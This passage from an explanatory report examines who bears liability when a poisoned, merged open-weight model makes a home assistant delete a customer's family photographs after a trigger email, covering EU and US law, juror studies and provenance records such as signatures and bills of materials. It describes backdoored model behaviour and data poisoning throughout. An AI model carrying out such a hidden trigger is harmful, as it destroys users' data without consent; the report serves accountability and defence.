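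This objection works against a duty to guarantee that the model has no backdoor, but it is much weaker against a duty to limit what a bad model can do. The company could have made the assistant ask before deleting anything, or kept deleted files for 30 days. Neither precaution requires finding the backdoor, and either could have saved the photographs. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about businesses that use AI agents in regulated work. It says that reviewing an agent's decisions afterwards can't be enough, and that the business has to restrict the agent by technical means.

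### Following control and knowledge

Reed and colleagues would still hold the business that uses the AI mainly responsible, but they also want each party's responsibility to reflect its contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Microsoft, a large AI supplier, funded the research, although their proposal would require more of suppliers than current rules do.

This approach is appealing because it requires only what each party could do. The hobbyist knew which dataset the training used, whoever made the merge knew which models went into it, and only the German company knew that the finished assistant would be able to delete family photographs. Each could reasonably be required to act on what they knew and pass on what the next party needed.

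The party that knows about a risk is often not the one that can control it. Reed and colleagues point out that a business may not hear about a risk because its supplier keeps it confidential or hasn't noticed it, or because the risk arises only when several parts interact. If responsibility requires both knowledge and control, there may be no responsible party.

A company that never asks where its model came from will know less than one that does, but it shouldn't benefit from its ignorance. Hilbert's standard, what a party knew or should have known, deals with this problem. The German company may not have known that the merge was poisoned, but it knew that it couldn't tell who had made the merge.

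### Giving each party a share

Hilbert wants to trace the human decisions behind a system, from the choice of training objective to the system's use, and give each party a share of the responsibility. The advantage is that nobody can escape responsibility just by blaming someone else. The base-model company would answer for how it tested and described its model, the hobbyist for the fine-tuning, and the German company for the permissions it gave the assistant.

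If the poisoned dataset, the fine-tuning, the merge and the permission to delete files were each necessary for the whole loss, the causes alone can't determine each party's percentage share. Hilbert accepts this, and says that the law has always divided fault by a rule instead of calculating each share as a precise probability.

Missing parties are a bigger problem. Suppose everyone agrees that the planter bears 80% of the responsibility for a €5,000 loss, the German company 15%, and the account that made the merge 5%. If each pays only its own share, and nobody can find the planter or the person behind the account, the customer receives only the German company's €750. Hilbert describes the decisions behind an AI system as the acts of identifiable people. That may be true in principle, but it doesn't help the customer if nobody can identify them.

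He offers two ways to fill the gap. One is to make each responsible party owe the full amount when nobody can divide the harm. The German company would then pay €5,000 and try to recover the rest. For the customer, this is almost the same as holding the company responsible for everything.

The other is a common fund. The United States taxes each dose of certain vaccines to compensate people the vaccines may have injured, and about 60% of the fund's awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar levy on commercial AI products could pay the customer while the investigation continued. But a flat levy would cost careful and careless companies the same, so careless companies would also need to face some penalty.

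### When every component was harmless alone

In another version of the case, the hobbyist's model and the other public model both pass every test, and the assistant becomes dangerous only after someone merges them. If an attacker designed one of the models to work this way, the attacker is still to blame. Whoever merged the models helped cause the loss unknowingly, and by Thompson's standard their ignorance is an excuse unless they skipped a test they should have run.

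The German company's position is worse in this version. Earlier contributors had nothing to find, but the company had the merged model, which already contained the dangerous behaviour. It couldn't excuse itself by saying that every component had passed inspection, because it was selling the combination.

Two harmless models may also have interacted badly without anyone planning it. Reed and colleagues recognise that individually reasonable choices can combine to cause a failure for which nobody is fully morally responsible. In that case, a search for whoever planted a backdoor would find no one, and there would be no blame to divide. The customer would get a remedy only if somebody had a duty to repair the harm without being at fault.

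The victim would be unable to tell whether somebody had planned the harm, and investigators might be unable to tell either. If compensation depended on proving that somebody had planned it, she could lose it because nobody could find out.

### Volunteers and sharing sites

The hobbyist gave the model away, earned nothing from it and made the German company no promises. It would be harsh to make the hobbyist pay for harm from every use a stranger might find for it. But giving something away doesn't remove all responsibility for it. Someone who hands out free food at a street party doesn't have to test it in a laboratory, but they shouldn't serve anything they suspect has gone off, and they should say if it contains nuts.

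A volunteer's duties could be similarly modest. The hobbyist should name the base model and dataset, mention any known problems, and warn people or withdraw the model if someone reports a serious fault. These duties are mostly about being honest, so they take little time or money. A hobbyist who hid a known problem would be to blame, even if they shared the model out of generosity.

Heavier duties could seriously damage open sharing. A volunteer facing a large claim over a free model might stop publishing, or publish anonymously, which would make backdoors harder to trace. Large companies could afford lawyers and insurance, so they would come to control more of the supply chain. The threat of a lawsuit would not have provided the extra help that the overworked volunteer who ran XZ Utils needed.

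Hilbert replies that adequate warnings could move responsibility from the model's developer to those who deploy and use it, without stifling open-source innovation. He gives no evidence of how volunteers would react. The hobbyist also can't warn about a backdoor they don't know exists, and an attacker can copy the same warning onto a poisoned model. A better reply is that the heavy duties don't have to fall on volunteers. A company that turns a free model into a paid product can take on the duty to compensate customers, which leaves the volunteer with the duty to be honest.

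The objection deserves some scepticism when it comes from large companies. Cooper and colleagues recall that the software industry persuaded the US Congress decades ago that legal constraints would stifle innovation. An argument for shielding hobbyists doesn't automatically apply to a corporation that publishes a model to win customers for its other services.

Sharing sites fall between the two. Cobbe and colleagues say that some parties provide only supporting services and don't meaningfully affect the outcome, and a site that merely stores files might claim to be one. But a site may also recommend models, and it is the only party that sees every upload. It can keep login records and preserve old versions of files far more easily than anyone downstream could.

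No one can reasonably expect a site to guarantee millions of models, and a site shouldn't publicly accuse an uploader because of one scanner alarm. Its duty becomes much stronger once it receives a credible report. A site that leaves a package up after learning that it deletes people's files is to blame for the next loss in a way that it wasn't for the first.

### Whether checking was feasible and who benefited

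Nobody disputes that whoever planted the backdoor is to blame. People disagree about what the other parties could feasibly have checked, and whether benefiting from a product creates a duty to the people it harms.

| Party | What it could feasibly have done | What it gained |
|---|---|---|
| Base-model company | Test its model and state the limits | Reputation, and perhaps customers |
| Dataset's author | Say where the examples came from | Nothing known |
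| Hobbyist | Read a sample of the data and name the source | Perhaps some recognition |
| Account that made the merge | Name the source models and test the result | Unknown |
| Sharing site | Keep records and act on reports | Traffic, and perhaps fees |
| German company | Scan the model, limit deletions and keep backups | Income from sales |

If checks were cheap and reliable, most of the disagreement would disappear. The German company would be at fault for skipping them, whether judged by its choice of parts, its control over the product or its share of the responsibility. Running no scan at all is hard to defend, even though a clean scan can't prove that the company did enough.

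The standard will also change. Cooper and colleagues note that programmers treated certain bugs as inevitable until better tools made them look like negligence. A company that fails to use a detection method today might have an excuse that it won't have in five years.

If no feasible check would have found the backdoor, nobody is to blame for failing to find it. Someone who thinks only fault creates a duty to compensate would leave the loss with the customer, unless the company should have limited the damage in some other way. Someone who thinks benefit creates that duty would pass the loss to the company, which earned money from the assistant and avoided the cost of building its own model. The company can also spread the cost across its customers. If one customer in 10,000 loses €5,000, full compensation adds 50 cents per customer to the company's costs.

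Benefit can't be the only test, because the customer also benefited from the assistant, and the base-model company may have gained some prestige. The case for making the German company pay is stronger because it profited from the product and decided to let it delete files, while the hobbyist did neither. The company should therefore compensate the customer even if it was not at fault, then try to recover the money from anyone upstream it can show was at fault.

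## Who must pay under the law?

The French customer's strongest legal claim is against the German company that sold her the assistant. New EU rules let her win without proving that the company was careless or knowing who planted the backdoor. In the United States, a customer in her position would usually have to prove carelessness, and how much she recovered could depend on which state she lived in.

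### The new EU directive

Product liability law determines who pays when a defective product causes harm. In the EU, this liability has been strict since 1985, so a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defect even if it took all reasonable care. The old rules did not mention software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces them and makes software a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

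The directive covers products that first go on the market after 8 December 2026. (The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed the date from 9 December.) The 1985 rules still apply to earlier products, although the law firm Jones Day warns that a substantial modification or update could bring them under the new rules.

A directive requires member states to change their own laws, and a customer generally can't rely on it directly in a lawsuit against a company. The deadline is 9 December 2026, and many countries look likely to miss it. In late summer, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, and twelve with no published draft. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated*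 (2026), so at least four of the 27 countries have finished.

The true number may be higher, because Slovakia and the Netherlands were also close to adoption. But the counts don't fully agree. In early November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) listed only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Sweden's bill would take effect on 1 January 2027, about three weeks late, according to the Swedish parliament's notice *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December.

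France's progress matters most for this customer, because a product liability claim in the EU normally follows the law of the country where the victim lives, if the product was on sale there. France had set up a working group by late summer but had not published a draft. If France is still late in implementing the directive when she loses her photographs, a French court would have to interpret existing French law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows. If that left her without compensation, she might have a claim against the French state for missing the deadline.

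Suppose instead that France has caught up, and that the German company launches the assistant in 2027.

### What the customer can claim for

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and only for three kinds of damage: death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property other than the defective product itself; and the destruction or corruption of data, such as the family photographs.

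The rule for data is stricter than the rule for property. The customer could claim for a laptop she uses for both work and leisure, but not for files she uses even partly for work. A professional photographer who kept family pictures in her portfolio, for example, would probably get nothing for them. The recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of the directive, contradict Eversheds Sutherland's description of the exclusion as covering only data that people use exclusively for work.

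Her compensation might also be small. The directive covers material losses, such as the cost of recovering deleted files, but she may have none if she can restore the files from a backup for free. If the photographs are gone for good, her loss is mostly sentimental, and the directive covers that only as far as national law does. French courts compensate emotional harm fairly readily, while German law mostly limits these awards to injuries to a person's body, health or freedom.

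A small claim for property damage is possible because the directive removes the old €500 threshold. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) advises companies to treat backup and restore features as a way to control their liability.

If the assistant had sent her photographs to a stranger instead of deleting them, the directive would not help her, because it does not cover invasions of privacy alone. She would have to use data protection law. The German company also can't use the directive to recover its own losses, such as refunds and lost customers.

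### Which parties the directive reaches

The German company is the assistant's manufacturer. It is liable for any defective component it built in, even one it got for free, and its terms of service can't exclude that liability. The other parties' liability is less straightforward. The table assumes that the backdoor came from the household dataset.

| Party | Likely position under the directive | Main reason |
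|---|---|---|
| German company | Liable | It made and sold the finished product |
| Base-model company | Not liable | Its model had no defect |
| Dataset's author | Not liable | The author gave the data away, and a dataset may not be a product |
| Hobbyist | Not liable | The model was free and non-commercial |
| Account that made the merge | Not liable, unless it belongs to a business | The same exclusion as for the hobbyist |
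| Sharing site | Probably not liable | It only hosted other people's free software |

These answers concern only the directive. Whoever planted the backdoor would still owe damages under ordinary national law, as would anyone who knowingly sent an email to trigger it.

The hobbyist is not liable because Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. The European Parliament and Council explain in the recitals that they did not want to hamper innovation or research. When a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, the manufacturer, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in the software. This is close to the moral argument that volunteers should owe only a duty to be honest.

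The exclusion does not fit AI models perfectly. The recitals describe open-source software as having openly shared source code that anyone may use, modify and redistribute. Weights are not source code, and many public models have licences that forbid some uses. A hobbyist who releases a model under such a licence might fall outside the exclusion, but would probably still not be liable, because the directive applies only to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

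That condition would be harder to apply to the base-model company if its model had contained the backdoor. A free supply can still be commercial, and one example in the recitals is software that people get in exchange for their personal data. But the recitals leave open whether publishing a model to attract customers to paid services is enough, so courts will have to decide.

They may also have to decide whether a dataset is a component or information. The directive covers intangible components, but it doesn't treat information as a product, and its recitals list e-books, media files and bare source code as examples of information. A file of sample conversations looks more like an e-book than a program, so a business that sold a poisoned dataset could argue that the directive doesn't apply to it. The customer could reply that the data became part of the assistant when a model was trained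 on it.

A business that changes someone else's product can become a manufacturer too. Under Article 8, this happens if it substantially modifies the product outside the original maker's control and then puts it on the market. Where product safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original maker's risk assessment did not foresee.
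- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI*, a German article on the reform, says that training an AI on one's own data could qualify. A modifier can still avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part it didn't change. A business that edited only the chat template could probably prove this, but it would be much harder after a merge, which can change almost every weight in the model.

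The directive is also meant to give victims someone to sue in the EU when the manufacturer is elsewhere. They can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative and, if there is neither, against a fulfilment service provider. But the directive defines fulfilment services by warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching, which a download doesn't require. A European customer who downloads an assistant directly from a foreign manufacturer with no EU representative might therefore be able to sue only that manufacturer.

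An authorised representative may also have too little money to pay. A&O Shearman reports that Germany's parliament has asked the government to consider a privately financed compensation fund and compulsory insurance for these representatives, but the request is not binding.

### Proving a defect in a model

Under Article 10, the customer must prove that she suffered damage, that the assistant was defective, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can rightly expect. An assistant that destroys a customer's files because of a phrase in an email should count as defective, and a general warning that AI makes mistakes would not change this.

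She would struggle to prove any of this from the outside, so the directive gives her several kinds of help:

- If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose what it has, such as activity logs and the results of its scans. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use.
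- If the evidence is still too technical for her to prove her case, she need only show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the damage. The court then presumes the rest.

Under the recitals, machine learning is a reason for using the last rule, and she does not have to explain how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions, for example with logs showing that she asked the assistant to clear out old files and approved the deletion.

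National versions of these rules already differ. The directive requires "excessive difficulties" before a court lowers the standard of proof, but Finland and Sweden left "excessive" out of their drafts. According to Jones Day, Sweden thinks the presumptions effectively reverse the burden of proof, which the EU did not intend.

German courts can order third parties, as well as defendants, to disclose evidence. A court could ask a sharing site for its upload records, or a supplier for details of its training data. If a third party refuses, the court can't presume a defect, because the refusal isn't the defendant's fault. The court can impose penalties, but these would have little effect on a site with no presence in Europe.

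### The defence that nobody could have found it

The German company's best defence is probably Article 11(1)(e), which frees a company from liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so the company could not escape liability by showing that its own engineers had never heard of backdoor scanners.

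The proofs that some backdoors are undetectable might support this defence, but they help little if the backdoor came from ordinary poisoned data. The company has to prove the defence, so it would first need to show which kind of backdoor it had. Showing that one scanner missed the backdoor would not be enough.

A 1995 German case under the old rules suggests another difficulty. A mineral-water bottle had exploded because of a tiny crack. Germany's Federal Court of Justice did not accept that the defence applied just because the bottler could not find the crack in that particular bottle, since the danger of cracked bottles was well known. The danger of backdoored models is well known too, so the German company could lose on the same reasoning. A French court would not have to follow the German ruling, and the company could argue that a flaw in every copy of a model is different from a crack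 in one bottle.

The company's ability to update the assistant also makes the defence harder to use. The defence takes account of knowledge for as long as the product stays under the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer that can send out updates keeps control. If researchers published a scanner in 2028 that could find the backdoor, the company would probably lose the defence for files that disappeared in 2029.

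The customer could also avoid the argument by describing the defect differently. She could say that the assistant was unsafe because it could permanently delete files without asking her first. Anyone at the company could have discovered that in an afternoon.

Article 18 lets member states exclude the defence in some circumstances. Finland has long excluded it and plans to continue, so a Finnish customer would not face it. Germany is keeping the defence for everything except genetically engineered products.

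### Whether anyone has to identify the planter

The customer doesn't need to know who planted the backdoor. Under Article 13, a company's liability for a defective product is not reduced if someone else's act also contributed to the damage. The recitals give the example of a third party exploiting a security vulnerability. If several businesses are liable for the same damage, Article 12 lets her claim the full amount from any of them.

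She has three years to claim compensation from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and a business liable for it. Her right to compensation also expires ten years after the product went on the market, extended to 25 years only for injuries that are slow to appear. A backdoor that stayed dormant for eleven years could therefore destroy her files too late for her to claim, unless a substantial modification had restarted the ten years.

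After paying her, the German company does not always need to identify who planted the backdoor to recover its money. Article 14 lets the company seek repayment from any other liable business, and a business that supplied a defective component is liable even if someone else planted the backdoor in it. Suppose the German company had bought the merged model from a software firm in Spain. It would need to prove that the model was defective when the firm supplied it, but not who had poisoned it. The Spanish firm could then make a claim against its own suppliers.

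In the home-assistant case, however, the German company took free components from people the directive doesn't cover, so Article 14 gives it no claim against the hobbyist or the dataset's author. It would have to rely on ordinary national law, which generally requires it to find a particular person and prove that they were at fault. The hobbyist may not have been at fault, so recovering the money probably does depend on finding whoever planted the backdoor.

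Contracts can also block repayment. A company that uses a small software business's component can agree not to seek repayment from that business, although this can't reduce what the customer receives. Open licences commonly disclaim liability, but someone who planted a backdoor could not rely on such a disclaimer in Germany, where nobody can exclude liability for deliberate harm in advance.

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault claims easier. It would have helped victims get evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, according to Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026). Claims against a careless or malicious contributor whom the product rules don't cover therefore depend on national law.

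### Negligence and product liability in the United States

Liability law in the United States varies by state. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) say that no American jurisdiction has enacted a strict liability rule for AI products. Suppose an American company had sold the same assistant to a customer in California.

She could sue the company for negligence. She would have to show that it owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused her loss, that the loss was foreseeable, and that the law compensates that kind of loss. Letting an assistant delete files permanently without asking looks careless. The argument that the company should have scanned the model is weaker. If a reasonable scan would have missed the backdoor, she would have lost the photographs anyway, so the failure to scan did not cause the loss.

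She might instead criticise how the company chose the model. American law can make a business liable for negligent selection if it hires someone without proper checks and that person harms others, and for negligent supervision if it fails to monitor them. Gabison and Xian (2025) apply both ideas to AI agents in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*. If a court agreed to treat software like a person the company had hired, taking a model from an account whose owner nobody can identify would be a good example of careless selection.

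Under strict product liability, she would not have to prove carelessness and could sue any business in the chain that sold the product. But American courts traditionally ask whether a service provider took reasonable care, and Gabison and Xian point out that software resembles both a product and a service. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed. The parties later settled, so the case left the wider question open.

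If the assistant is a product, the company's liability depends partly on the type of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, and the maker is liable for it even if it was careful. The backdoor seems to fit this definition, since the company never intended it to be there. But manufacturing defects normally affect only a few items, and this flaw is in every copy, like a design defect. For a design defect, many states require the customer to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. She could point to an assistant that asks for confirmation before deleting anything.

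Her claim might still fail because of the kind of loss she suffered. American courts often deny tort compensation for purely financial losses, and they have disagreed about whether deleted data counts as damaged property.

### When a crime breaks the chain of causation

The American company could argue that a criminal caused the loss. In American law, a later crime can break the chain of causation between a careless act and the harm, leaving only the criminal liable. The argument usually fails if that kind of crime was the reason the defendant should have been careful. A hotel that gives a room key to anyone who asks can't escape liability by pointing out that a thief used the key. A company that took no precautions against malicious components would be in a similar position.

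An act can also break the chain of causation only if it comes after the defendant's carelessness. The planter acted before the company chose the package, so the company could point only to the later email, whose sender may not have known what it would do. The base-model company would have a stronger argument, because it released a clean model before the planter acted.

### When the victim can't say which defendant harmed her

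Two California cases help victims who can't identify the person responsible. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired at a quail in the direction of a third member of their party, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove whose gun it had come from. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury, and since neither could, each was liable for all of it.

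*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Years later, some of their daughters developed cancer, and Judith Sindell could not find out which of about 200 manufacturers had made the pills her mother took. The court did not apply *Summers*, because the responsible manufacturer might not have been among the few she sued. Instead, it made each defendant pay according to its share of the market, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills:

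payment = total damages × defendant's share of the market

Neither rule suits a typical model supply chain. Both hunters in *Summers* had carelessly fired a gun, but most contributors to the home assistant may not have been careless, and whoever planted the backdoor may not be in court. In *Sindell*, all the manufacturers made the same dangerous drug, so a company with 20% of the market had probably caused about 20% of the injuries. A base model, a dataset and a chat template are different things, and the popularity of each doesn't show how likely it was to contain the backdoor.

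The rules might work in unusual cases. *Summers* could apply if two people had each ignored credible reports that their models deleted files, someone had merged the two models, and nobody could recover the originals to see which one caused the harm. *Sindell* could apply if several businesses sold identical copies of a backdoored model and a victim could not tell whose copy she had used. If businesses with 90% of the sales were in court, she would recover about 90% of her loss. But many states have refused to adopt market-share liability.

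The reasoning in an older case, *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), suits supply chains better. A patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. He could not know what had happened while he was unconscious, so the California Supreme Court expected the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him to explain it. The contributors to a model also know far more about its history than the customer does. But the medical staff had all been looking after the same patient, whereas the hobbyist and the dataset's author may never have heard of each other or of the customer.

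The customer also may not need these doctrines, because she knows which company sold her the assistant. The uncertainty about who is responsible further upstream matters to her mainly if the seller wins its case or can't pay.

### How jurors divide the fault

Even if the customer wins, she could receive less because the planter is absent. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault, so she could lose whatever share a jury assigned to the planter. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full amount from the seller.

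States use different versions of these rules. The American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law often influence judges, recommends an exception that closely fits backdoors. Under this exception, a defendant that is liable for failing to protect someone from a particular deliberate wrong should pay the wrongdoer's share as well as its own.

Nguyen and colleagues tested how people divide fault when AI causes harm. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each of them two of four invented accidents to judge as mock jurors. In one, an AI system deleted important business data. The experiment had three phases:

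1. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it, and the AI system itself.
2. The researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and can't be at fault in law, and asked them to divide the fault again.
3. They learned how the law turns percentages of fault into money, then divided the fault a final time with a calculator showing what each party would pay. A randomly chosen third learned only rules under which payments rise gradually with fault. The others learned one rule with a sharp threshold, such as joint liability.

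In the first phase, 69 (36%) of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks on both accidents assigned the AI system some of the fault in at least one. One participant assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The deployer's share would rise to 55% if it took over the AI's share, or to about 47% if the other three parties' shares all grew in proportion. The participant instead reduced the deployer's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25%.

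In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73%), participants moved at least some of the AI's share to the victim or the user instead of giving it all to the deployer. By the more lenient proportional measure, they did so in 26 of 95 (27%). A victim who is assigned more of the fault could receive less compensation. In the data-loss case, where the victim had ignored two emails recommending backups and labels, participants assigned him an average of 41% of the fault in the second phase. The home-assistant customer might face similar criticism if she had ignored advice to back up her photographs. Under EU law, too, a victim's own negligence can reduce compensation.

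The researchers then checked whether participants changed their findings to get victims more money. The share of judgments that let the victim collect in full from the deployer rose by only 0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.4 to 7.5) when participants learned about joint liability. Across all four threshold rules, the share of judgments on the victim's side of the threshold rose by 3.9 points (0.3 to 7.6). Judgments crossed a threshold in 10 of 258 cases among participants who had learned about it and in 3 of 131 among those who had not.

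Nguyen and colleagues propose joint liability for businesses and people who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. They argue that jurors would be unlikely to invent fault just to make a company pay. The experiment found only small changes, which supports their argument, but it could not rule out a shift of several percentage points from joint liability. Participants also worked alone, while real jurors discuss a case. All four harms were accidental, so the results don't show how jurors would treat a company that had been careless about someone else's deliberate attack. Jurors might assign nearly all the fault to the attacker, which would make the choice between joint and proportionate liability especially important.

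From January 2027, Colorado courts will divide responsibility between the developers and deployers of certain automated decision systems according to their relative fault. The law covers discrimination claims, so it would not help someone whose photographs had disappeared.

### Reform in the United Kingdom

British product liability law still follows the EU's 1985 rules, through the Consumer Protection Act 1987. On 8 October 2026, the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, proposed treating software and AI systems as products under the strict liability regime. According to Legal 500, the consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and the Commission expects to publish a final report in late 2027. The government would then decide whether to change the law, so British customers can't yet rely on the proposals.

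Northern Ireland is an exception because the UK's post-Brexit agreement with the EU requires it to adopt the new directive by the same deadline as the member states. Eversheds Sutherland found no significant progress there as of September. The same assistant could soon come under different rules in Belfast and London. British companies that sell to customers in the EU will also have to deal with the directive.

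### Collecting money across borders

A judgment helps the customer only if she can make the defendant pay. This is relatively easy within the EU. She can sue the German company in France and enforce the judgment in Germany without a German court's prior approval. The EU also has a simplified procedure for cross-border claims of up to €5,000, which she can use without a lawyer, although a dispute over the inner workings of an AI model might be too complicated for it.

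Outside the EU, she would usually have to ask a court in the defendant's country to recognise the judgment. That court might refuse if it thought the French court had no authority over the defendant, or that the defendant had not received proper notice. Some countries enforce foreign judgments only under a treaty or if the other country enforces theirs.

The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, which applies between the EU and a few other countries, including the UK, might not help. Its rule for harm outside a contract covers death, physical injury and damage to tangible property, and requires the defendant to have acted in the country whose court gave the judgment. Digital photographs are not tangible, and the hobbyist trained the model at home in another country. The convention's other routes to recognition mostly require a closer connection between the defendant and France, or the defendant's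 consent. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it, so recognition there depends mainly on state law.

The German company would face the same obstacles if it tried to recover its money from someone upstream. It would need the real name of whoever planted the backdoor, an address for the court papers, a court willing to enforce the judgment, and assets worth seizing. Legal costs abroad could easily exceed one customer's €5,000. The company might consider suing worthwhile if thousands of customers had lost files, but an individual who planted the backdoor would be unlikely to have enough money to cover all the losses.

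## Which records and checks would make tracing possible?

Tracing a backdoor often fails because nobody kept the records an investigator needs. In the home-assistant case, the contributors could have recorded which models and data they used, and some of those records would have taken almost no effort to keep.

### Signatures

To sign a file, a contributor's computer calculates a *hash*, the file's short fingerprint, and signs it with the contributor's secret key. A model usually consists of many files, so CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends signing a single list of all their hashes. (CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, is an industry group.)

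A valid signature proves that nobody has changed the files since the key holder signed them, but not that the files were harmless, because someone who plants a backdoor can also sign the result. The signature also identifies a key rather than a person. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a way to tie the signature to the identity of the system that produced the model. An investigator could then identify that system, although an attacker who takes it over could sign in its name.

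The signature also can't reveal tampering that happened before signing. CoSAI therefore advises developers to sign a model as early as possible, since an insider could alter it between training and publication. CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) extends this advice to the copies that developers save during training, because an insider could alter one and force training to restart from it.

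CoSAI overstates the value of signing when it says that signing makes producers immune to negligence claims. If a developer carelessly trained a model on poisoned data and then signed it, the signature would prove only that the poisoned model came from that developer.

Microsoft and NVIDIA gave signatures a central place in a joint paper on open-weight models in October 2026. Help Net Security reports that they advise companies to establish where a model came from before testing how it behaves, because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is". This order makes sense because a good test result is worth little if a different file later runs. They also tell companies to record the integrity of any unsigned model as an open risk, which the German company would have had to do for its package.

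It is unclear how many published models are signed. NVIDIA signs the models in its own catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) says that checking the signatures on download is still a manual step. In 2024, Hugging Face let uploaders sign their changes but had no stated policy on signing, according to *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024).

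A developer's signature on a model may not cover the file that people run, which is often a compressed copy made by someone else. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) asked whether outsiders could repeat the compression and get exactly the same file. They examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories in one popular compressed format. None recorded the software environment used to produce the file, such as the compiler settings, which can affect the result, but outsiders could get the original weights and any calibration file for 148 of them.

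Better documentation would solve much of the tracing problem. In a trial on four repositories, the published information was not enough to reproduce the main compressed files. After Liu and Tsai supplied two missing details about the compression, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly. An exact match shows that whoever compressed the model added nothing during that step. But a backdoor in the original weights would remain, and the match would not reveal it.

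### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components. For a model, it can include the parent models, datasets, licences and software. CoSAI's supply-chain paper proposes that developers also record each dataset's version, origin, hash, processing and share of the training mix. An investigator with such a list knows which models and data to test, but the list includes only what somebody declared.

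NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) announces joint guidance from the cybersecurity agencies of eight countries, including Australia, Japan, the UK and the US. The March 2026 guidance tells organisations to require bills of materials for AI, keep a register of the model versions they have approved, and test outside data in isolation before using it. It also suggests writing audit rights into contracts. Those rights could help the German company with a commercial supplier, but not with an account that nobody can identify. The guidance warns that hashes and signatures can't reveal changes made to data before it was published.

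Few models come with enough information to fill in an AI bill of materials. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) automatically generated these lists for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The lists scored 54 out of 100 for completeness on average, and the best scored 68.7. Only 39% named a dataset. Almost all included a description of the model, but only 211 of these descriptions were meaningful.

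The generator probably missed some information. It found no training details or statement of intended use for any of the models, although model cards often include these in their ordinary text. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may have affected the results.

A complete list can also be false. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) notes that uploaders can edit or remove a model's records, and that a model supposedly trained from scratch may be a modified copy of another. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) suggests that buyers combine a bill of materials with technical checks, which could include lineage tests.

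Signing the list would help too, because the contributor could not easily deny making it. CoSAI argues that buyers could then stop trusting anyone they caught making a false claim. OpenSSF, the group behind a common format for model signatures, is working with CoSAI to add details to it, such as training-data sources and hardware.

### Kept versions and training logs

An investigator can test a model's earlier versions only if someone kept them. The most useful records are copies of the model saved during training, an exact copy of the training data, and the code, settings and random choices used.

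Most companies can afford to store saved copies of a model. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes per weight, takes up 14 gigabytes, so 100 copies take up 1.4 terabytes, which costs roughly $30 a month at ordinary cloud prices. Repeating the training from those copies also requires the training program's internal records, which can be several times larger.

The main weakness is that the culprit may control the log. Contributors could reduce this problem by publishing a hash of each record when they make it. They then couldn't rewrite a record unnoticed after an incident, though the hash doesn't show that the record was true in the first place.

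### Checking that the stated data produced the weights

The hobbyist could name the household dataset but have trained on an altered copy. *Verifiable training* tries to rule this out by showing that a model's weights came from the stated data and code. A checker can repeat the training, rely on special hardware, or ask for a mathematical proof.

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, designed a way to check a company that a customer has paid to fine-tune a model:

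1. The customer publishes the starting weights, dataset, settings and random choices.
2. The company trains the model, saves its state at regular intervals, and makes a commitment to these records that it can't later change.
3. A random draw then selects some of the intervals, and a group of checkers repeats them.
4. The checkers compare their results with the company's. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the checkers allow for differences of the size seen in honest runs.

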